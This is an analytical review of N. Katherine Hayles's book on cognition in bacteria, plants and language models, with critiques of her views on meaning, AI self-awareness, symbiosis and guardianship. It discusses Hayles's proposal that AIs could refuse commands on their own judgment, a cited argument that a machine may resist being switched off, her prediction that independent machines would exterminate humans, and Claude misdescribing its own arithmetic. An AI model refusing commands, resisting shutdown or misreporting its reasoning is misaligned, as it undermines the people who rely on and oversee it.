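These connections are weak because GPT-3 has no experience of the things its words name. It learned that "tree" goes with "bark", "leaves" and "roots" without encountering a tree, whereas a child learns "cup" together with the cup itself, the drink and the person holding it. Hayles calls the result a "systemic fragility of reference" and expects it to show within a couple of paragraphs of the program's writing. When philosophers were debating whether GPT-3 was conscious, someone put the question to the program. It replied that it was a cold, calculating machine that felt nothing, but also that it was answering only to defend its honor.

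Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues were harsher in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", arguing that a language model stitches together sequences of words without reference to meaning and that readers supply the meaning. In a separate paper, Bender and Alexander Koller defined linguistic meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.

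Hayles's main reply is that words also get meaning from other words, since otherwise dictionaries would be useless. In a podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), she gives the example of "democracy", which names an idea rather than an object. She also draws on the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who holds that meaning comes in degrees and arises from networks of connections to objects or to other words. On this view, an LLM partly understands the word "tree".

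I would not rely much on the dictionary, since it helps only people who already know some of its words from elsewhere. Someone who knew no Chinese could follow a Chinese dictionary from entry to entry forever without learning what any of the words mean.

People learn "democracy" through other words, but they learned many of those words by living among the things the words name. Manning's position is more defensible because he claims only partial meaning. Neither reply addresses intention, the other half of Bender and Koller's definition. Hayles can reject that half, since she holds that trees can mean things without intending them, but then the two sides are using "meaning" in different senses.

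The German scholar Hannes Bajohr calls a modern AI model just a statistical function that predicts likely continuations. Hayles answers that he overlooks correlation and inference, and that a system using only next-word probability could never write a proof or working code. But correlation and inference are how the model arrives at its probabilities. "Predicting the next word" describes the model's task, not how the model does it, so Bajohr's description could be accurate even if LLMs make inferences.

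### Causality, reasoning and creativity

In the subtitle of the book's seventh chapter, *GPT-4*, Hayles announces "the leap from correlation to causality." That leap is hard to establish from conversation alone, because a model can repeat the many statements about causes found in books. A more convincing test would describe an unfamiliar system to the model and ask what would happen if someone changed one part.

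When Damiani raised this chapter in April 2025 and mentioned newer work on reasoning, Hayles admitted that parts of the book were obsolete. She said the big discovery since she wrote it was that many LLMs use heuristics, quick rules that work well enough, rather than reasoning as such. The Anthropic study from the previous month partly supports her. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to get the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do.

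Heuristics and reasoning can coexist, however, as they do in people. Developers now train models to work through a problem at length before answering. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by 2026 AI was proving results that mathematicians had been unable to prove. The phrase "heuristics, not reasoning" no longer adequately describes these systems, whatever they do internally.

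Hayles's claim about world models also needs qualifying. In *Subversion of the Human Aura*, Hayles (2023) says that GPT-3 has a model only of language, not of the world, and she repeats this about LLMs in the May 2025 essay. On The Good Robot, she gives the example that an AI can't work out the height of a small stack of coins. But the United States Mint publishes the thickness of its coins, so finding the height requires only looking up the thicknesses and adding them, which doesn't take a body.

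Experiments on smaller models show that a model trained on sequences can learn something about the world behind them, but that good predictions don't guarantee it has. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Changing that representation changed the moves it predicted. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces involved, it did not arrive at Newton's law of gravity. Many current models also take in images and sound, so they can connect the word "tree" to images and sounds as well as to other words.

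In chapter 7, Hayles also considers what creativity would mean for an AI. The British Society for Literature and Science review quotes her imagining AIs that invent interesting problems in data compression and make "indigenous" art that only other AIs could appreciate. She proposes letting creative systems turn down work, and Larsen quotes her from page 176 as saying that an AI could refuse a command based on its own judgment of whether the problem is interesting. But she also wants regulation to protect human safety and rights.

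This proposal conflicts with the May essay, where Hayles lists a lack of emotions, desires and preferences among LLMs' limitations. A system without preferences can't find a problem dull. Engineers could have it score problems for novelty and reject those that score badly, but the judgment would then be partly theirs.

Hayles is more tentative about whether AI could have an aesthetic of its own. She told Damiani that she had spent a few days reading AI-written novels such as *Dinner Depression* (2019), which make no sense by human standards. She wondered whether one might be better than another by some nonhuman standard, but admitted that people have no insight into what that standard would be.

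### Hayles's conversations about Henry James

In October 2024, Hayles held several sessions with ChatGPT about Henry James's story *The Figure in the Carpet* (1896). In the story, the novelist Hugh Vereker tells a young critic that a hidden idea runs through all his work. The critic's friend George Corvick discovers the idea but dies before publishing it, and the reader never learns what it was. Hayles chose the story because critics have never agreed on its meaning. She also saw an analogy with LLMs, because the human sense of self runs throughout their training texts but they have access to it only from outside.

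ChatGPT made some basic mistakes. In one session it gave the novelist's name, Vereker, to the young critic and said the novelist had no name. In another it called the novelist "the Master", an expression James doesn't use in the story. Hayles suspects that the model was confused by the word "unnamed", which critics apply to the narrator and which works almost like a name. The model may simply have mixed up the characters.

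Hayles then asked ChatGPT to interpret the story. When she asked why Corvick could find the secret and the narrator couldn't, it credited Corvick's fresh perspective and open mind, an explanation she found little support for in the text. It agreed that the secret could be a joke by James, but softened "joke" to "playful commentary". When she asked what the story reveals about the self, it discussed the narrator's search for identity, his faulty assumptions and his dependence on other people's opinions. Hayles would have given this answer an A in a student essay. She concludes that the responses are very far from strings of merely probable words.

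The sessions show that the model could write competent criticism, but not how much of it was original, because people have been writing about this story for more than a century. Hayles tried to ask questions that published critics had not answered, but she couldn't check the training data. She also chose which answers to quote and graded them herself. A new, unpublished story and graders who didn't know which answers came from a machine would have made a better test. Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun of Kenyon College came a little closer to this when they had an instructor grade two pieces by GPT-3 as undergraduate work. Hayles reports that the pieces received an A and an A-.

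It is also unclear which model she tested. She identifies it as ChatGPT 3.5, but OpenAI had begun replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o mini in ChatGPT that July. Neither was the strongest model available, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what LLMs could do even then.

### Selves, awareness and memory

Hayles believes that LLMs have a kind of awareness, though one so different from human experience that she prefers not to call it consciousness. She says they are aware of themselves as cognitive entities but don't have selves in the human sense. They lack emotions, physical experience, a social environment and long-term memory.

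Her evidence for this awareness comes largely from what the models say about themselves, and she trusts some of these statements more than others. Blake Lemoine, whom Google fired after he declared LaMDA sentient, published a conversation in which LaMDA said that it felt joy and feared being turned off. Hayles is wary of this, since LaMDA could have taken such statements from human texts. Yet when ChatGPT said that human texts reflect the wonders and challenges of being human, she took this to suggest a strong realization that it was not human. It also told her that it had no personal perspectives or beliefs. But developers can train a chatbot to describe its limits this way, as she acknowledges elsewhere in the essay, so ChatGPT's denials are weak evidence of self-awareness if LaMDA's claims are weak evidence of a self.

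Hayles writes that an LLM loses all memory of a session once it ends, but this was already out of date when the essay appeared. OpenAI had begun giving ChatGPT a memory across sessions in 2024, and in April 2025 extended it to draw on a user's past conversations. Hayles is still right about the network itself, because this memory supplies the model with stored information and leaves its weights unchanged. Researchers are also working on models that keep learning by updating their weights. In June 2025, a team at MIT described SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training examples and updates its weights with them, although it tended to forget earlier material as it learned.

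Hayles suggests that long-term memory might help an LLM develop a self. But memory looks less decisive in her own example of Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Jimmie could no longer form new memories, and Sacks wondered whether he still had a soul, but decided that he did.

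## The case against human superiority and what Hayles proposes instead

Hayles uses her claims about bacteria, plants and language models to support a political argument. It runs roughly like this:

1. People believe that human cognition is superior to every other kind.
2. They conclude that they have a right to dominate other species and use the planet's resources for themselves.
3. By acting on that conclusion, they have helped cause the present ecological crises.
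4. The belief is mistaken, because all living things and some machines are cognitive, and humans depend on them.
5. People should therefore stop putting themselves at the center.

Hayles told Damiani that the belief in human superiority was "a driving force" in the crises, and in the May 2025 essay she calls anthropocentrism "a major factor" in the destruction of ecosystems. Neither claim rules out other causes, so pointing to population growth or cheap coal wouldn't refute her. But she needs evidence that the belief made a difference, and in her interviews and essays she only asserts that it did.

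In 1967 the historian Lynn White blamed the ecological crisis largely on the Christian teaching that nature exists to serve people, which is close to Hayles's view. A year later the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan pointed out that China had old traditions of reverence for nature and had lost much of its forest anyway. Tuan's comparison suggests that better beliefs may not be enough, though it doesn't prove that beliefs are irrelevant. Fishing fleets can deplete a sea even if no one feels superior to fish, because each boat keeps its own catch while all of them share the loss. Organisms can even cause a planetary catastrophe without holding any beliefs, as cyanobacteria did more than two billion years ago when they filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time.

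The conclusion also doesn't depend on the claim that all life is cognitive. Superior cognition wouldn't give humans a right to dominate, just as being cleverer than a neighbor doesn't give someone a right to the neighbor's garden. Someone could accept this and still think that bacteria have no cognition. Self-interest also supports the conclusion, since people need soil, insects and gut microbes whether or not any of these interpret signs. Some of what needs protecting, such as glaciers, isn't cognitive by Hayles's own criteria.

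Conversely, someone could accept that all life is cognitive and still rank humans first. Hayles comes close to this on The Good Robot, where she says that no other species can write a symphony, construct a mathematical proof or send a rocket to the moon. She asks how to recognize these abilities without losing respect for other cognizers.

The claim about cognition matters more if the aim is to care about organisms for their own sake. Hayles told Damiani that conscious life makes up only five or ten percent of the planet's biomass. Even that figure is too high if only animals are conscious, because a 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo found that animals make up less than half a percent. An ethics based on consciousness would therefore exclude nearly all living matter, which one based on cognition could include. But Hayles would still have to explain why cognition without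 consciousness matters morally, since it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a bacterium if nothing feels good or bad to it.

### Symbiosis and the ten-to-one claim

Hayles's other reason for rejecting human superiority is that humans have never been self-sufficient. In biology, symbiosis means two species living in close association. It can benefit both, as in her example of the cattle egret, which eats insects off a cow's back, or it can be parasitic, benefiting one species at the other's expense. Hayles says that every human is a holobiont, the biological term for an organism together with its microbes.

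Hayles told Damiani it was "a fact" that nonhuman cells in the body outnumber human cells by about ten to one, but that ratio is out of date. Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016), in *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells*, traced the bacteria count to a rough calculation from the 1970s, which multiplied 100 billion bacteria per gram by one liter of gut contents, or about a kilogram, to get 100 trillion. But bacteria are that dense only in the colon, which holds about 0.4 liters. For a 70-kilogram man, the new estimate was 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. For a typical woman, who has less blood and so fewer red cells, the ratio was 2.2 to 1. *All That Glitters Ain't Gold*, a 2025 review of myths about gut microbes, also gives roughly equal numbers.

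The old ratio holds only if human cells without a nucleus, mostly red blood cells, don't count. That leaves about 3 trillion human cells.

The correction barely weakens Hayles's argument, because human dependence on bacteria isn't determined by how many there are. All the bacteria in the body weigh about 0.2 kilograms, and Sender and colleagues say the lower ratio doesn't reduce the bacteria's biological importance. Mitochondria, which they also mention, are a better example for her. They supply most human cells with energy, descend from bacteria that moved into other cells long ago, and probably outnumber the body's bacteria several times over.

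Hayles holds that an organism can be open to its environment and still be an individual. She adopts Donna Haraway's idea of sympoiesis, or making together, but keeps the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Here she draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a system can take in any amount of information but processes it only in its own categories, as a doctor sorts a patient's complaints into anemia or heart trouble.

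Her example is Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. Hayles thinks Anna must have made this decision as an individual, because it is disastrous for her microbes. The example is vivid but awkward, because Hayles says on The Good Robot that organisms' decisions universally favor their own survival, and Anna's doesn't. The harm to the microbes also doesn't rule out their influence, since parasites sometimes harm themselves by killing their hosts. The weaker claim that people act as individuals, even though gut bacteria may influence their choices, seems right and is all Hayles needs.

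### Emergences and reversible internality

Hayles fits human dependence into a longer history of what she calls emergences. She describes three first-order emergences. In the first, quantum phenomena become definite when something measures them, an idea she takes from Karen Barad's reading of the physicist Niels Bohr. In the second, complex organisms evolve from single cells. In the third, humans become human partly through their tools, as the philosopher Bernard Stiegler argued. Fire, for example, changed the jaw and tongue, which helped make language possible. Second-order emergences occur when these once separate domains begin to interact. One example is gene editing, in which people use a bacterial defense and computers to alter other species and themselves.

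The quantum part seems the least useful. Hayles says that people bring reality into existence by interacting with it, but physicists disagree about what measurement does, and many accounts of it don't require an observer with a mind. Gene editing involves evolution and technology, and her account of it doesn't depend on Barad's view of measurement. Her main point, that technology now changes the course of evolution much faster than fire did, doesn't depend on the quantum part either.

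Hayles also expects the results to be hard to predict. She cites the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who argues that evolution moves into "adjacent possibles", niches that didn't exist until something else evolved. For example, once a fish has a lung with some water in it, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live there. Nobody could have listed that niche before lungs existed. Hayles attributes the unpredictability to the intentions and selections of living organisms, but random mutation would produce plenty of it without any intentions.

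Reversible internality is her method for questioning how people frame such relationships. She applies it to Jennifer Gabrys's Smart Forests Atlas, a project about digital sensors in forests. One can think of the forest as a source of data inside the digital system, or of the digital system as inside the forest, which then becomes a complex analog computer. Hayles told Damiani that the two frames lead to very different ethical imperatives, but she didn't say what they were. Presumably the first prompts people to ask whether the data are accurate, and the second whether the sensors disturb the forest. In the British Society for Literature and Science review, Bowden notes that Hayles's view of bacteria as partners in gene editing is another such reversal.

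This is a good way to notice an assumption, but it doesn't show which frame is better. A timber company, for example, could agree that a forest is a computer and then try to optimize it.

### Technosymbiosis and the danger from machines

Hayles (2023) extends symbiosis to machines in *Technosymbiosis*, offering the title word as a better metaphor for AI's relation to its environment. The metaphor connects powerful computers with environmental crises and challenges the idea that only humans make meaning. But it leaves out ownership, because unlike the egret, AI systems belong to companies that decide what they are for. In the May essay Hayles worries about the dominance of a few large firms, yet "technosymbiosis" refers only to humans and machines.

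On page 99 of the book, Hayles compares two predictions. The biologist Lynn Margulis and her son Dorion Sagan wrote that machines have a less bleak future than humans. James Lovelock, who developed Gaia theory with Margulis, imagined machines that write their own code and no longer obey people, but still want their help keeping the Earth cool. In her summary of the book, Hayles calls Lovelock's hope "wistful". She thinks such machines are far more likely to try to exterminate humans as soon as possible, given how much humans have warmed the planet.

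That is a startling prediction in a book about living with nonhuman partners, and her reason for it is weak. Humanity's record on warming would count against humans only if the machines had the goal of keeping the planet cool. Researchers who worry about AI usually argue instead that a machine with almost any goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off or using resources it needs. That argument doesn't depend on the climate and would have supported Hayles's prediction better.

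Her prediction can be consistent with technosymbiosis, because she says the term, like symbiosis in biology, includes the possibility of harm. Today's AI systems need people to build their chips and keep the power on, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop working. Lovelock's machines might not need people. Symbiosis would then protect humans only while the machines still needed them, and a hopeful case for it ought to explain how to preserve that dependence. In the summary, Hayles instead leaves "the risky game of prediction" and turns to how algorithms already shape human decisions.

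In the May essay, Hayles says she is more interested in exploring possibilities than in "prophesying doom". The dangers she lists include disinformation, handing human judgment to machines, criminal uses and AI's energy use. She does not include machines that try to kill people. She hopes that LLMs will mostly amplify human intelligence, and her examples range from protein research to birthday presents for her granddaughter. She ends by predicting that humans and AI will evolve together "for better or worse", unless environmental collapse or nuclear war prevents it.

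Hayles is free to write about benefits, and in the essay she doesn't withdraw what she said about extermination. But anyone who thinks independent machines would probably try to kill everyone has a strong reason to ask whether people should build them. Hayles doesn't ask this, which makes her hope for symbiosis harder to accept.

### Shared agency and three robot novels

Hayles also thinks humans have already lost the kind of control that Lovelock's machines would take away. She says that agency in a cognitive assemblage is distributed, and that it is "a disastrous mistake" to suppose that only the humans have any. She even doubts that people have free will when they act as part of an assemblage.

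Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and a hurried employee accepts the recommendation. The software, the employee, the engineers and the managers all contributed to the refusal, and Hayles is right that it wasn't one person's free choice. But the applicant still needs somebody to appeal to, and contributing to an outcome is different from being answerable for it. The bank, unlike the software, can reverse the decision and pay compensation. If distributed agency meant distributed blame, any company that used an algorithm could avoid some of the responsibility for its decisions.

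Hayles also needs to distinguish agency from responsibility, because she goes on to give humans special responsibilities. She could say that many things have agency, but responsibility belongs to those who can foresee and prevent harm.

Novelists have imagined machines that might one day share that responsibility. Chapter 8 discusses three novels about conscious robots. Hayles had examined the same novels in her 2023 essay on the "human aura". In its abstract, she says that such robots, if they ever exist, will have bodies profoundly different from human ones, and asks whether fiction will explore the differences or gloss over them.

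In Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019), the robot Adam is so honest that it gives the authorities evidence against its owner's girlfriend, and the owner attacks it with a hammer. Klara, the artificial companion who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), observes people closely but believes that the Sun can heal a sick girl, a mistake that makes sense in the umwelt of a machine that runs on sunlight. Annalee Newitz's *Autonomous* (2017) follows a military robot in a society where robots have to work off the cost of making them and humans can become indentured too.

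*Artificial Flesh* (2023), an essay on rights in recent culture, groups McEwan's and Ishiguro's novels with other works about a world in which humans and nonhumans both have agency. The novels help us think about what people might owe a conscious machine, but they provide less guidance about LLMs, to which Hayles attributes no emotions or desires.

### From liberal humanism to guardianship

The indenture in *Autonomous* has a real history, which matters to Hayles's criticism of liberal humanism. John Locke argued that people own their bodies, and therefore their labor and what they build with it. Hayles grants that this was an improvement for former serfs. But it coexisted with slavery, and in the last chapter she cites the scholar Lisa Lowe, who argues that these gains depended on servitude elsewhere, including the labor of plantation workers who had no leisure themselves but made it possible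 for middle-class English people.

Hayles calls this "a sort of zero-sum game", which seems too strong as a general rule, since many people gained both freedom and leisure after slavery ended. The history could show that liberal principles are wrong, but it could also show that liberals failed to apply them to everyone. Opponents of slavery could use the idea of self-ownership to argue the latter.

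Hayles's own objections are mostly of the second kind. She says nonconscious cognition may not be rational in the way a syllogism is, people in assemblages may not have free will, and holobionts may not be individuals. A liberal could accept much of this, because a right to vote or to refuse surgery doesn't require a person to be perfectly rational or free of microbes. Hayles herself insists that people can act as individuals. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *N. Katherine Hayles visits School of Cybernetics* (2025), a report on a public talk, she also criticizes the emphasis on individual autonomy in early cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. But she thinks cybernetics can now help people act more sustainably by connecting them with nonhumans, technology and the environment.

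Hayles's alternative is ecological relationality. Its central idea, which Larsen quotes from page 219, is that humans should become guardians responsible for "the welfare of all cognitive beings, biological as well as technical".

The role of guardian seems to restore part of the privilege that the book attacks, because a guardian has authority over a ward and decides what is good for it. The book's abstract describes humans as the only species capable of positive action on a global scale, and they have that capability largely because of their cognition. The idea also resembles the Christian doctrine of stewardship, in which people look after creation on God's behalf and still rank above the animals.

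Hayles has a good reply, though. Parents are more capable than small children, which gives them duties but doesn't entitle them to exploit the children. Under guardianship, humans' greater capability likewise means that they owe more, not that they may take what they want. This is a real moral change, but it rejects the inference from superiority to domination while leaving human superiority in place, at least in the ability to act globally.

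The harder problem is deciding what guardians should do when their wards' interests conflict. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is a cognitive being on Hayles's account, so a doctor who prescribes antibiotics sacrifices its welfare for the patient's. Most people would choose the patient, probably because the patient can suffer, but that makes consciousness rather than cognition the basis for the choice. A guardian also has to judge welfare from outside the ward's umwelt, and it is unclear what welfare would consist of for an LLM without desires. Guardians would also be looking after beings that want to kill them if independent machines are as dangerous as Hayles predicts.

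### The AI Act and "The Ministry for the Future"

Hayles's practical proposals are less radical than her philosophy. Larsen reports that she examines the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (page 177) as a possible political solution. The Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risks. The Act is an odd model for a book against anthropocentrism, because its first article says that part of its purpose is to promote "human-centric" AI. The same article also mentions environmental protection, but the Act gives other species no standing of their own. Hayles may think that AI needs rules now and that better ones can come later.

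Hayles also wants to reform capitalism. Larsen quotes her from page 232 as wanting rules that "turn the energies of capitalism toward planetary health and sustainability". Hayles notes that no planetary body oversees human impacts such as climate change and pollution.

Hayles's book ends with Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), which imagines a ministry that represents future generations and living things that can't speak for themselves. This comes close to guardianship in institutional form. On The Good Robot, Hayles calls the novel "unabashedly utopian" and admits that some of its solutions are far-fetched. She mentions its prediction that young protesters in Hong Kong would prevail against the Chinese authorities, which didn't happen. She still thinks people need this kind of optimism, because she sees the alternative as giving up and partying until the apocalypse.

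The novel supports her politics better than it supports her diagnosis. One of the ministry's main successes is a currency that central banks pay to those who keep carbon out of the atmosphere. An oil executive could take the money, leave the oil in the ground and still believe that humans are superior to everything else. Robinson also has saboteurs bring down passenger planes to frighten people out of flying, so even in his utopia, change doesn't come through persuasion alone.

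Bowden found the book's perspective on the human role "surprisingly compelling", and Larsen thought it succeeded in shifting readers' thinking, but neither asks whether a change in thinking would reduce the damage. Larsen's complaint that the ending doesn't explain how the umwelten fit together also matters for the politics, because without that explanation Hayles's guardians know whom they are responsible for but have little idea how helping one will affect the others.
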